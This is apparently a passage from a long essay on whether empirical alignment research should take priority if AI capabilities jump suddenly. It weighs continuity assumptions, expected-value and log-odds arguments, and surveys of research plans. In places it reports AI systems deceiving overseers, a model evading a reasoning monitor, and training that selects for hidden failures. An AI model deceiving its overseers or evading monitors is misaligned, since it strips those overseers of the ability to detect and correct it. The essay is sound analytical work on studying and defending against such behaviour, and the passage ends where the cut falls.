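# The case for prioritizing empirical alignment work even if AI capabilities jump suddenly

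## Empirical alignment work and what a sudden jump would change

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. Much of it consists of experiments on existing models, the large neural networks behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. Researchers train a model in some new way, or give it a test, and observe what it does. The value of these experiments seems to depend on how closely today's models resemble the far more capable ones that could one day do great harm. Some people in the field expect a sudden jump in AI capabilities to end that resemblance, but some of them still favour the experiments.

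### What the work looks like

Developers define misalignment slightly differently. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's safety plan for artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that matches the top one percent of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. It counts a system as misaligned when the system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent, for example by giving confident answers that it knows are wrong but that stand up to human checking. If an AI running a power grid burns out a line because it did not know the line needed maintenance, Shah and colleagues class that as a mistake, and they expect ordinary safety engineering to cope with most mistakes. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) defines misalignment more broadly, as any behaviour out of line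 with relevant human values, instructions, goals or intent.

Empirical alignment work means running experiments on existing AI models to make them do what developers intend, or to find out when they do not. OpenAI's work on critiques has the first aim. Developers often train a model on people's ratings of its answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback, but the raters miss errors. OpenAI had AI systems write critiques of the answers and found that the critiques helped people notice more flaws.

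Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and a developer can run a monitor, a separate program that reads the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. Google tested whether Gemini 4 Argon, a model from October 2026, could get past such a monitor. According to *Gemini 4 Argon*, Zvi Mowshowitz's review of the model's safety documents, it often can when it has a motive to, but its performance on hard tasks suffers. A developer can learn from a result like this roughly how far to trust the monitor on Argon, but it is less clear what anyone can learn about a much more capable successor.

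Prosaic alignment, which people often confuse with empirical alignment, is the project of aligning advanced AI on the assumption that developers will build it with roughly today's machine-learning methods. "Prosaic" describes the kind of AI the researcher has in mind, while "empirical" describes how the researcher works. A researcher can therefore do prosaic alignment without running experiments, for example by working out on paper whether two neural networks arguing opposite sides before a human judge could keep each other honest. Agent foundations, by contrast, is theoretical research on goals, reasoning and agency that is meant to apply however the AI is built. Shah and colleagues take an approach that is both prosaic and largely empirical, and they give timing as a reason. Some approaches might offer stronger theoretical guarantees, but nobody knows whether they will be ready in time,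 whereas empirical ones will be ready sooner, though imperfect.

### What counts as a jump

A discontinuity, or jump, is a large rise in general capability out of proportion to the rise in inputs such as computing power and research effort, so earlier systems are a poor guide to later ones.

This is not the same as fast progress. Treat the inputs as a single quantity *x*, and write *C* for capability and *t* for time. The speed of progress on the calendar is then a product:

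dC/dt = (dC/dx) × (dx/dt)

The speed of AI progress depends on how much capability each extra unit of input adds and how quickly the inputs grow. Suppose AI systems take over much of AI research and do ten years' worth in one. Inputs then grow much faster and progress becomes very fast, but there are still intermediate systems that somebody could test along the way. In a jump, the capability added per unit of input rises sharply, so a modest addition of computing power or one new idea produces an enormous gain at once, and the intermediate systems never exist.

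Jan Kulveit's *Continuity Assumptions* (2022) illustrates the distinction with two drawings of a cliff. One is a true step, and the other is a slope so steep that it looks like a step from far away. On the slope there are systems "somewhere in between", such as ones that try to deceive people and are bad at it. A commenter on the post asked what practical use continuity has if an AI trains from the level of a preschooler to superintelligence in 24 hours. Kulveit replied that a developer with sensible oversight could still notice and stop, though he conceded that this takes a fast control loop. The commenter seems to be right as far as research goes. An intermediate system that exists for one afternoon is of little use to a researcher whose experiments take months, unless AI systems are running the experiments too. Shah and colleagues do suggest handing more safety tasks to AI if progress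 speeds up that much.

A jump in one skill does not count either. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016, was far ahead of earlier Go programs, but it could only play Go. Kulveit notes that even this leap looks much smaller when progress is plotted against learning effort instead of time.

Mathematics in 2026 is harder to classify. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, recounts that OpenAI had been posing open problems to its models for more than a year, and that groundbreaking results began once it moved to a model somewhat better at predicting text. The change was modest when measured by text prediction but large to the mathematicians watching the answers come in, so whether a jump has happened can depend on what one plots. Another commenter on Kulveit's post pointed out that Nate Soares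 and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who expect jumps, also expect that somebody will be able to draw a smooth curve afterwards. They doubt that this curve will track what has the most practical impact, or that anyone can identify it beforehand.

Soares also coined the phrase "sharp left turn" for a point at which an AI's capabilities generalize widely and its alignment does not. A jump on its own implies only that capabilities generalize, and why alignment might fail to do so is a question about what training puts into a model. Kulveit, who leans towards continuity himself, tabulates how the world looks to people who expect such a jump. In their view, AI systems before the jump are too weak to kill anyone or to help solve alignment, and a misaligned system is not competent at hiding its misalignment. After the jump, AI systems are strong enough both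 to kill people and to help solve alignment. An unaligned system then kills by default, and it models its overseers so well that they cannot notice its deception.

A jump world is a future in which dangerous capability arrives through a discontinuity, and a gradual world is one in which it arrives through a series of similar, testable systems. A future with several surprises at harmless levels of capability would still be a gradual world if capability rose step by step through the dangerous range.

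In *takes on takeoff*, the alignment researcher Leo Gao describes three ways a jump could happen. First, some group might find a technique that nobody had thought of or made to work. Second, a known technique that fails at small scale might start working with ten or a hundred times the computing power, and bring a different kind of internal processing with it. Third, the processing might stay the same in kind but pass a threshold beyond which behaviour changes a great deal. Only the first clearly threatens the prosaic assumption, because in the other two developers still use roughly today's methods. The third is the most hopeful for empirical work, since Gao thinks some properties that researchers could rely on might stay constant across the threshold.

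### What a jump would break

Gao also lists the reasons to care whether progress is discontinuous. The first, which he gives more weight than all the others combined, is that alignment techniques that work before the jump may work much less well after it, or not at all. For example, a monitor that reads a model's reasoning is useful only while the model has to write its reasoning down. If a successor can do the hard parts silently, the monitor will keep running without flagging any problem.

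A sudden jump could also undermine research, not just techniques. If the later systems differ in kind, researchers working before the jump can't study the relevant systems, and their findings may hold only for the earlier ones. Gao adds that success on the earlier systems may create a false sense of security, which could leave matters worse than if there had been no research.

Warnings would also come too late. A "warning shot" is an accident or near miss bad enough to alarm everyone but mild enough to survive. In a sudden jump, the time between the warning shot and the catastrophe shrinks, and Gao allows that the catastrophe may come first. It also becomes harder to tell when danger is near and to coordinate a slowdown. In Kulveit's toy example, a developer trains a large model and keeps testing it on a set of deception tasks. If progress is continuous, the model does not go from hopeless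 at deception to lethal in one training step, so at some stage the developer has a system with deceptive tendencies but little skill. Researchers could test their ideas on that system, and sceptics could examine it themselves. A sudden jump could skip that stage. This would be a serious loss even if every alignment technique carried over perfectly, because governments and companies would have had no reason to adopt the techniques.

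Several alignment proposals rely on AI systems to oversee slightly smarter ones. In recursive reward modelling, which Gao mentions, people use AI assistants to help them judge a stronger model's work, and that model can then help judge the next. This requires small capability gaps between successive models, and a sudden jump would remove an intermediate model. Shah and colleagues say that supervising a more capable system gets harder as the gap widens, and their own plan uses AI for part of the oversight of sufficiently powerful systems.

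### Developers count on continuity

Google DeepMind's approach, as Shah and colleagues describe it, explicitly relies on "approximate continuity", which means roughly that general AI capabilities will not make large discontinuous jumps if inputs such as computing power and research effort rise fairly gradually. This assumption does not limit how fast capabilities improve in calendar time, and they think it plausible that automated research will accelerate itself. If the assumption holds, they argue, developers can test the approach on each new generation of AI and catch other assumptions that turn out false as capabilities improve. The approach also has to work only for AI that might plausibly appear over the next several increases in scale, rather than for arbitrarily capable AI.

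They acknowledge that if AI went in a single step from current chatbots to a system that made all human economic activity obsolete, they think it very likely that they would have failed to foresee some major problem. They also leave the novel risks of superintelligence to future work. *Core Assumptions About AGI Development*, a web summary of the plan, supports the assumption by citing the rarity of large jumps in highly optimized domains. That is a reasonable starting point, but it depends on AI research being highly optimized. Gao treats the efficiency of the research market as one factor in how likely a surprise breakthrough is, and he is very unsure about it.

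OpenAI says it used to think of AGI as a discontinuous moment when AI systems would go from toy problems to changing the world, but now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. In a discontinuous world, it argues, people can only practise for the moment by treating today's systems with far more caution than their apparent power calls for. It cites its initial decision to withhold GPT-2, a 2019 language model, as an example. In a continuous world, OpenAI says, the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one, and releasing models to the public helps.

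Miles Brundage, formerly OpenAI's head of policy research, disputed this account, objecting that the gradual release of GPT-2 already followed the step-by-step approach, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory* (2025). MIRI's *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"* finds the messaging on pace confusing and asks what "continuous" means. The question is fair because OpenAI, unlike Google DeepMind, does not separate continuity in inputs from continuity in time. Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, argues that phase changes can occur between one model and the next, after which the old precautions stop working or no longer fit the threat. OpenAI itself grants that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive for later ones.

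OpenAI's contrast ties learning from current systems to the continuous view, as though anyone who expected a jump would have to do something else. People who expect a jump and still favour empirical work reject that link.

### The pace of progress in late 2026

Recent data show acceleration at some developers, but this is weaker evidence for a jump than it may look. The most striking figures concern pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text. The loss is the average of −log *p* over the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so lower is better. OpenAI reports losses on its internal code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for the model that began solving open mathematical problems. The company's plot of these losses shows a steep acceleration in 2026.

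The acceleration looks steep partly because the earlier period was flat. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz observes that loss hardly moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, although later stages of training improved the models greatly over that time. He also mentions Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the graph is an artifact of measurement, which he doubts but does not rule out. OpenAI attributes the acceleration mostly to long-running investments in research and computing power, and less to automation. If these inputs account for the fall in loss, it was fast progress rather than a sudden jump.

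METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found that capabilities at Anthropic on well-defined tasks were improving at about twice the pace of March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR attributes roughly 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI in research but regards that figure as very uncertain. Readers have to take much of this on trust because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz concedes that one could use the public models alone to argue for a single step up at Anthropic's Mythos model and an otherwise unchanged rate, but he thinks only a faster trend fits once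 the unreleased models are included.

Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, also attributes the recent leap in the lab's models to AI that helps build its successors. He said so in an interview with the Financial Times, which Mathur (2026) describes in *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*. Mathur gives no figure for the effect, so it is hard to compare with METR's estimate for Anthropic.

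The better reason to take a jump seriously is Pachocki's forecast in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI could bring an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, much as it did in mathematics. He doubts that alignment and monitoring would advance fast enough to keep up. Such advances would increase the capability gained from each unit of computing power, and if they took little extra research effort, they would meet the definition of a jump. Nobody can tell from present trends whether this will happen. Even people who agree that a jump is likely disagree about where the next alignment researcher should work.

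## The argument from tractability, premise by premise

The next alignment researcher does the most good where extra work makes the most difference, and that need not be in the most probable future. People who expect a jump and still favour experiments on current models rely on this point. Their argument has four premises:

1. The future is either a jump world or a gradual world.
2. In a jump world, extra effort changes the chance of a good outcome very little.
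3. In a gradual world, extra empirical work changes that chance a lot.
4. Effort should go where its expected effect is largest.

The conclusion is that the next unit of effort should go into empirical work even if a jump is more likely than gradual progress. This follows only if the gap between "little" and "a lot" is large enough to make up for the lower probability of a gradual world, so the argument needs some arithmetic.

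### The formula

Write P(*w*) for the probability of a world *w*, and Δ(*a*, *w*) for the number of percentage points that one more unit of work *a* adds to the chance of success in that world. Success means that humanity gets through the arrival of very capable AI without a catastrophe, and a unit could be one researcher's year. The expected value of the work is the sum over worlds of probability times change:

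EV(*a*) = Σ P(*w*) × Δ(*a*, *w*)

The formula gives the increase in the overall chance of success, as judged today. So a cautious person has no special reason to reject it as a gamble, at least if avoiding catastrophe is all that counts.

The claim that the future holds either a jump or gradual progress is close to true by definition. The argument doesn't need exactly two worlds, since mild and severe jumps can each have their own term in the sum. The alignment researcher Tamsin Leake points out that whether alignment is hard is a logical fact, the same in every timeline, so it is a mistake to picture possible worlds as separate places, some of which researchers can save. Much the same is true of jumps, insofar as they depend on how machine learning works. A 20% chance of a gradual world mostly reflects ignorance about a single fact, and if that fact turns out the wrong way, most of the effort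 spent on gradual worlds is lost at once.

A bigger gap in the formula is that it treats the probability of each world as fixed, when some efforts could change it. Suppose the chance of success is 50% in a gradual world and 1% in a jump world. A policy that lowered the probability of a jump from 80% to 79% would add about half a percentage point to the overall chance of success, which is more than a unit of either kind of research adds in the example below. The argument from tractability only compares kinds of research, so it does not show that research is the best use of effort.

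Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) also separates probability from effect, but for the choice of whether to plan for AGI arriving soon or late. It uses "leverage" for the expected impact of a strategy if a given scenario comes about. Some people argue that very short timelines have higher leverage, and Forethought thinks they miss major considerations on the other side. A copy of the note on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Are short AI timelines really higher leverage*, lists the expected value of the future as another neglected consideration. In the formula above, this would be an extra factor for each world. If surviving a jump led to a much worse future than surviving gradual progress, a point of success would be worth less in the jump world. People who make the argument from tractability treat the two successes as equally good, usually without mentioning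 it.

### An illustrative example

Nobody has measured any of the numbers in this example. They only show how the argument works. Suppose that a unit of empirical work adds 1.0 percentage point to the chance of success in a gradual world and 0.05 in a jump world. A unit of theory, such as agent foundations, adds 0.1 in a gradual world and 0.2 in a jump world. The probability of a jump is 80%. Then:

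Empirical work: 0.2 × 1.0 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.20 + 0.04 = 0.24

Theory: 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.02 + 0.16 = 0.18

Empirical work comes out ahead by a third, even though a jump is four times as likely as gradual progress and theory is four times as useful if the jump happens.

Empirical work has an advantage of 0.9 points over theory in a gradual world, while theory has an advantage of 0.15 points in a jump world. The two tie when the odds of a jump equal the ratio of these advantages, 0.9 / 0.15 = 6, which is a probability of about 86%. Theory is the better choice if a jump is more likely than that.

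The ranking is sensitive to the estimates, as a few variations show:

| Change to the example | Empirical work at 80% | Theory at 80% | Break-even chance of a jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.24 | 0.18 | 86% |
| Theory adds 0.3 in jump worlds | 0.24 | 0.26 | 78% |
| Empirical work adds nothing in jump worlds | 0.20 | 0.18 | 82% |
| Empirical work adds 0.5 in gradual worlds | 0.14 | 0.18 | 73% |

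If a jump is 80% likely, the ranking flips when theory adds 0.3 percentage points to the chance of surviving it instead of 0.2. No study could settle a difference that small for an event nobody has seen. Two people can therefore agree that a jump is 80% likely and that little helps if it comes, and still disagree about where the next researcher should go.

Leake makes the same kind of comparison, weighing worlds where alignment is hard against worlds where it is easy, but reaches the opposite conclusion. Leake thinks the probability that alignment is hard is still high enough to make work on the hard version the better choice. The formula doesn't inherently favour empirical work, because its result depends on the numbers people put into it.

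The two smallest figures in the example, 0.05 and 0.1, measure how well work meant for one world carries over to the other. People often leave such figures out, and the two need not be similar in size. A commenter on *Broad Timelines*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, expects work focused on short AI timelines to carry over pretty well to longer ones, but expects less carry-over in the other direction. Here carry-over accounts for only 0.04 of empirical work's 0.24 points, but that is most of its 0.06 lead.

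### "Affectable worlds"

*Different senses of alignment by default* has a version of the argument that looks simpler. LessWrong automatically rejected the post under a rule against text written with language models, so it carries no authority, but it states the idea clearly. The post ranks five views of alignment from most to least optimistic. In the first three, AI turns out aligned without special effort, because intelligence itself brings good behaviour, because companies want to sell safe products, or because ordinary caution among staff and regulators covers what the market misses. The fourth is "tractable alignment", where success takes special but feasible effort. The fifth is that catastrophe is likely unless the world radically curtails AI development.

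The post defines affectable worlds as those where human choices have the greatest marginal impact, and it judges the tractable world to be the most affectable. Its author puts the probability of that world a bit below 50% but thinks it may still dominate the calculation, which runs:

expected value = P(world) × value of the intervention in that world × tractability of the intervention

Whether this counts tractability twice depends on what "value of the intervention" means. The product is correct if it means how much a good outcome in that world is worth, and tractability means how much the intervention raises the chance of that outcome. But the value of an intervention would normally mean the good it does, which already depends on how tractable the problem is, so multiplying by tractability again counts it twice.

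The post's reasons make the second reading hard to rule out. It argues that interventions in tractable worlds are relatively tractable, that they are less likely to go to waste, and that outcomes in those worlds vary a lot with special effort. These three reasons largely describe the same fact, that effort in those worlds changes the outcome.

Squaring the four effects in the illustrative example before weighting them gives empirical work a score of about 0.20 and theory about 0.03. Empirical work's lead grows from one third to six to one. The break-even probability of a jump rises from 86% to 96%, and giving theory 0.3 points in jump worlds no longer changes the ranking. This error would make the case for empirical work look almost impossible to overturn.

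The post also sorts worlds by how well alignment responds to effort, so it is nearly true by definition that the tractable world is the one we can affect most. Jump and gradual worlds differ in how capability grows. The claim that gradual worlds respond to effort therefore needs a separate argument, because alignment may come without special effort in some of them and be out of reach in others.

Finally, the post's formula covers one world at a time, so it omits an intervention's effects in the others and can hide harm. *Different senses of alignment by default* itself raises the worry that policies designed for an intractable world could be counterproductive in a tractable one. A sum over worlds would include that harm as a negative term.

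### Why low odds are hard to raise

The main concrete reason to think effort achieves little in a jump world is that nobody can test a technique on systems that do not exist yet. There is also a mathematical reason, which applies to any project with a very low chance of success.

If the probability of success is *p*, the odds are *p* / (1 − *p*), and the log-odds are the logarithm of that ratio. Suppose a unit of effort multiplies the odds by the same factor in every world, which amounts to adding a fixed amount *s* to the log-odds. When *s* is small, the probability then rises by about

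*p*(1 − *p*) × *s*

The multiplier *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25 at *p* = 50% and about 0.01 at *p* = 1%, so the same shift in log-odds moves the probability roughly 25 times as far at 50% as at 1%. For instance, a shift of 0.1 raises a probability of 50% to about 52.5%, but raises 1% to only about 1.1%. The graph of probability against log-odds is the logistic curve, which is S-shaped, steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends.

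Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI made the point in *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017), a dialogue between a security expert and an investor in a careless drone company. The investor pleads that raising the project's chance of being secure from 0% to 10% would be very valuable. The expert answers that tactful advice might quintuple the odds, from 1,000,000 to 1 against to 200,000 to 1 against, but that the chance would still round to 0.0%. A project that started at 15% would be worth the trouble. Quintupling its odds would raise its chance to about 47%, though the dialogue doesn't include this calculation.

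Applied to AI, this gives the claim about jump worlds some support. Suppose the chance of success is 50% in a gradual world and 1% in a jump world, and two kinds of work each help in only one of these worlds, shifting the log-odds of success there by the same amount. The work for gradual worlds has the higher expected value unless the probability of a jump exceeds 96%. If that probability is 80%, the work for gradual worlds still has the higher expected value as long as the chance of success in a jump world is below about 7%. The mathematics therefore supports the claim strongly for someone who is nearly hopeless about jump worlds, but much less for someone who thinks humanity has a 10% chance in them.

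Equal shifts are a convenient assumption but a bad one in several situations. The work may not apply at all, as when a reasoning monitor is used on a system that reasons silently. A field may be so neglected that its first good idea would be worth far more than the hundredth paper in a crowded field. Some problems are also all or nothing. If a plan needs three components and only one exists, finishing the second may not improve the odds at all, while then finishing the third improves them enormously.

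The assumption also fails when a probability of 50% reflects doubt about which kind of world this is. Suppose alignment in gradual worlds is equally likely to be easy, with a 99% chance of success, or close to hopeless, with a 1% chance. The average is 50%, but neither possibility lies on the steep middle of the curve. A shift of 0.1 in log-odds adds about 0.1 percentage points in either case, the same as in a jump world at 1%, so the 25-fold advantage disappears. This is a problem for the argument because many people's uncertainty about alignment looks like this. They don't know whether alignment is easy or hard, and they may have mistaken that for a belief that effort will decide the outcome.

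Log-odds are useful for estimating what effort achieves, but they are a poor measure to average across worlds. In 2022 Yudkowsky proposed using them as a goal. *MIRI's Death with Dignity but in 80 seconds* describes the proposal as a switch from wanting humanity to survive this century to wanting one's own actions to increase the log-odds that it does. Ranking actions by the overall log-odds of survival gives the same order as ranking them by the overall probability, because one rises whenever the other does. Averaging the log-odds of separate worlds can give a different order. Suppose a jump world and a gradual world are equally likely, and the chance of survival is 1% in the first and 50% in the second. Work that adds 0.2 to the log-odds in the jump world raises the average log-odds twice as much as work that adds 0.1 in the gradual world, but the gradual-world work adds more than ten times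 as much to the overall chance of survival. Counting progress in both worlds on the same log-odds scale therefore ignores the tractability argument rather than refuting it.

### Whether gradual worlds need the help

The logistic curve is as flat near 99% as it is near 1%. If gradual worlds are almost sure to go well, extra empirical work achieves as little there as it would in a hopeless world.

John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) makes an argument of this kind. In most technical fields, people try a design, see what goes wrong and fix it. Wentworth argues that humanity probably survives if this loop works for AI alignment, so people who want to reduce extinction risk should mostly focus on worlds where it fails. A sudden jump in capabilities is one of his examples, because the first system after the jump has to be designed correctly on the first try.

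How much this hurts the case for empirical work depends on what probability "probably" stands for. If gradual worlds have an 80% chance of success, the multiplier *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.16, about sixteen times its value in a world with a 1% chance. At 95% it is still about five times as large. The advantage disappears only at about 99%, and few people who worry about AI would put gradual worlds that high. Wentworth also moves from where the danger lies to where people should work, but that step depends on how much work can change the outcome. A world with a 99% chance of catastrophe is very dangerous, but preparing for it may still be a poor use of a year of research.

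His argument is more damaging in another way, because most of the failures he describes could happen without a sudden jump in capabilities. In one analogy, a software executive pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard, and they respond by making the software fail silently. Wentworth thinks training AI on human ratings has the same effect, because raters systematically overlook some problems and the training selects for behaviour they overlook. In another analogy, an AI designs a cheap fusion generator that works perfectly, and nobody thinks to ask whether it could be turned into a bomb. Leaded petrol, a real case, caused harm so slowly that a laboratory test would have needed decades to reveal it.

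So a gradual world may offer plenty of intermediate systems to test and still go badly, because the tests do not reveal the problem. This helps the argument from tractability, since gradual worlds are then not all safe. But it also means that the single figure of 1.0 for empirical work covers very different projects. An experiment that uncovers a hidden failure could be very valuable, while training that removes only the visible symptoms could do more harm than good if Wentworth is right, because it leaves developers more confident and no safer. On this argument, I would guess that differences between empirical projects matter about as much as the difference between empirical work and theory.

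### From a ranking to a mix

The figures 0.24 and 0.18 are marginal values, so they describe the next unit of effort, not the whole field. Returns usually diminish because the first researchers to study a problem pick the best experiments and later ones choose from what remains. As effort moves from theory to empirical work, the marginal value of empirical work falls and that of theory rises. Effort is best divided when the next unit would be equally valuable in either field.

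The best split can be far from choosing only one field. Suppose that empirical work and theory are the same size today and that the marginal value of each halves whenever it doubles in size. If the next unit of empirical work is worth 0.24 and the next unit of theory 0.18, the best split is in that ratio, or about 57% empirical work and 43% theory. If there are already nine experimenters for every theorist and the marginal values are the same, the best split is twelve to one in favor of empirical work. The best split therefore depends on the fields' current sizes and how quickly their returns fall, as well as on their marginal values.

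Individuals face a simpler decision than funders because one person's career barely changes the returns of a whole field, so they can choose whichever work has the higher marginal value. But a talent for theory can easily outweigh empirical work's one-third lead. Someone 50% more productive at theory than the average researcher adds 0.27 points by doing it, compared with 0.24 for average empirical work.

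Returns do not always diminish from the start. A theoretical programme may need a group of a certain size before its members can check and build on each other's ideas, and below that size extra money might achieve almost nothing. In that case, a token share for theory would be the worst option, and a funder should either support a large enough group or give nothing.

### Weighting a world and assuming it

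We can give gradual worlds more weight because effort counts for more there and still include jump worlds in the sum. If we instead assume that the world is gradual, we leave jump worlds out, and empirical work then beats theory by 1.0 to 0.1 no matter how likely a jump is.

The difference is greatest for plans that could do harm. Suppose that releasing powerful models early and widely, so that developers can learn from what goes wrong, adds 1.5 points to the chance of success in a gradual world but subtracts 0.4 in a jump world, where developers may be unable to recover from the first bad release. A planner who assumes a gradual world prefers this programme to ordinary empirical work, which adds only 1.0. But at an 80% chance of a jump, the programme's expected effect is 0.2 × 1.5 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.30 − 0.32 = −0.02 points, so it slightly lowers the overall chance of success.

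Yudkowsky warned against this kind of assumption in 2022, when he set out the log-odds goal. He was answering people who reason that if their scheme cannot work, everyone is doomed anyway, so they may as well act as though it can. Yudkowsky thinks they have stopped planning for the real world. He thinks the worlds that survive are ones where people kept facing their actual situation until something turned out to be easier than expected, and were then in a position to use it. He also doubts that anyone stops at one "comfortable improbability", because people will be tempted to assume away the next unwelcome fact too. If there were a sound argument for betting everything on an unlikely assumption, a person could use it only once.

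Three independent assumptions, each with a 30% chance of being true, have a 2.7% chance (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) of all being true. A plan that adds 1.0 percentage point only when all three hold has an expected value of 0.027 points, less than a sixth of theory's value in the illustrative example. If the assumptions tend to be true together, the joint probability is higher, but at most 30%. People who adopt assumptions one at a time as bad news arrives are unlikely to be keeping track of the joint probability or the plan's expected value.

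Jeffrey Ladish accepted the warning. In his reply, *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022), he says that he and Yudkowsky recommend the same strategy but differ over the mindset. He borrows an idea from the card game Magic: The Gathering. A player who is far behind stops trying to limit the losses, works out which cards could still win the game (the "outs"), and plays as if one of them will come. Ladish denies that he is telling people to assume comfortable improbabilities. He argues that any workable plan probably needs several things to go right, and that it is legitimate to work on one of them even if the others are unlikely to come together in time.

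This reply works for assumptions that both plans need equally. If empirical work and theory both help only when developers adopt the results, and the chance of that is 30%, both totals in the formula shrink to 30% of what they were and the ranking stays the same. But empirical work loses most of its effect if capabilities don't improve gradually, and theory does not. The calculation therefore has to include the real probability of gradual improvement.

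By that standard, empirical work need not be a bet on a convenient but unlikely assumption. The example gives a gradual world a 20% chance, but the sum also counts the other 80%, where capabilities jump and empirical work still does a little good. The greater danger is that people who enjoy running experiments will skew their estimates in its favor without noticing. At a 10% chance of a gradual world, empirical work scores 0.145 and theory 0.19, but raising that chance to 20% reverses the ranking.

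Joe Collman, one of Ladish's readers, objected that a Magic player knows which cards are in the deck, whereas nobody knows all the outs in real life. People may mistake something for an out, and they may think of only a small share of the outs that exist. If they assume there is no other way to win, a plan that looks sensible can therefore destroy chances they never noticed. Another commenter added that one out may be that the next few turns go better than expected, in which case ordinary good play beats almost any desperate gamble. A third worried that a hundred people, each playing to a different out, would work against each other.

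Ladish agreed that outs are very hard to find. He said he knew of none at the time and was working on things that an out might require. That is a reasonable way to act under this much ignorance, and it suits empirical work fairly well, because better tools and a better understanding of neural networks could help with plans that nobody has thought of yet. But the same ignorance weakens the claim that effort changes little in jump worlds. If someone puts the effect of theory there at 0.2 points because they can't think of a promising plan, their estimate reflects only the outs people know about. The example's conclusion reverses if the true figure is 0.3.

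## Whether anything useful can be done for worlds with a jump

How much extra effort could help in a world with a jump depends on what work people could do. Researchers could look for a theory of agency that holds however developers build the AI, or for alignment methods that work even if a model turns out as badly as it could. Governments could slow or halt AI development before the jump. All three look hard, but for different reasons, and AI's progress in mathematics during 2026 is relevant to some of them.

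### Soares's survey of research plans

In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), Nate Soares asked how each of about a dozen research plans would keep a highly capable system aimed at something its developers chose after a sharp left turn, when its abilities have spread far beyond its training. He thinks nobody knows how to build an AI that reliably turns as much matter as possible into diamond, even though diamond is a simple target, carbon atoms bonded in a particular lattice. Training could produce a system that makes diamond-like things in the training environments, but he expects it to do something else after the turn, much as humans invented birth control even though evolution selected them for reproducing.

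Soares thinks most of the plans take a solution to this problem for granted. One plan was to train AIs to be truthful and then ask them whether they were plotting anything. He objects that truth is harder to pin down than diamond, so a developer who could keep an AI truthful through a sharp left turn would already have solved the harder problem. Another plan, eliciting latent knowledge, trains a second system to report what the first one knows. Soares compares this to scanning the brains of our ancestors throughout evolution. The scanner decodes vision well enough but fails once they invent language and abstract mathematics. If the second system does keep up with the first, it has presumably gone through a sharp left turn too, and developers would still need a way to keep it honest.

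Eric Drexler proposed dividing AI into narrow services, none of which pursues goals of its own. Soares expected that the services would either be too weak to matter or include one that poses the whole alignment problem. Stuart Armstrong's company was building image classifiers that detect when their training labels fit more than one interpretation. Soares was happy for people to try such work but did not see how it would help direct a far more capable system.

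Several of the plans assume that an AI gets its abilities from training, so each training step can also improve its goals. Soares expects many of the gains in ability to come from outside training, in the way that much of what modern humans can do comes from culture and textbooks rather than genes. An AI could gain abilities that way without becoming better aligned.

Soares did find some work promising. John Wentworth was studying whether very different minds settle on the same concepts because of the world's structure. If they do, researchers might be able to find a concept like "diamond" inside an alien mind. Soares doubted it, but thought success would solve a large part of the problem. He also endorsed interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, though he thought its practitioners were aiming too low to reshape a mind after a sharp left turn. He approved of theorists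 such as Vanessa Kosoy and Scott Garrabrant, who work on poorly understood aspects of reasoning.

None of this supports the premise that effort achieves little in worlds with a jump. Soares called the problem "normally hard" and blamed the grim outlook on neglect. He said if two hundred people were pursuing a hundred largely independent plans of this quality, he would start to think the odds were favourable, even while doubting each one.

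His own figures are less encouraging. He expected theory like Kosoy's and Garrabrant's to need a century at the pace of the previous decade, with three to six people working on it. That comes to 300 to 600 person-years, which fifty people could finish in six to twelve years if the work divided perfectly. Fundamental research rarely divides that well, so even a much larger field might take decades.

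Paul Christiano, who had worked on eliciting latent knowledge, objected in the comments that Soares had not stated the problem concretely. Christiano prefers to work on the hardest difficulty he can describe, even if others remain. He wanted examples of the difficulty and of how it defeats particular approaches, not a formal definition. Another commenter replied that this assumes the problem is easy to state accurately, when stating it may be the hard part. A third pointed out that researchers could then spend forever trying to state a problem that does not exist.

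Christiano's request seems reasonable, and Soares partly met it. Soares describes specific ways the plan for eliciting latent knowledge could fail, but he mostly says of other plans that they don't address the problem. Without a clearer description of the problem, researchers can't tell whether a project is making progress on it, which is a reason to expect less from extra effort.

Rohin Shah, the lead author of Google DeepMind's safety plan, also replied. He said his work doesn't address the sharp left turn because he thinks one is unlikely. He denied reasoning that a sharp left turn would be hopeless and that people should therefore ignore it. So at least one prominent supporter of empirical work does not rely on the argument from tractability.

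### Agent foundations

The main attraction of agent foundations is that a jump in capabilities cannot invalidate a theorem. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) explains one of the field's best results, which concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual cooperation to mutual betrayal. In the version considered here, the players are computer programs that can read each other's code. One such program, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it.

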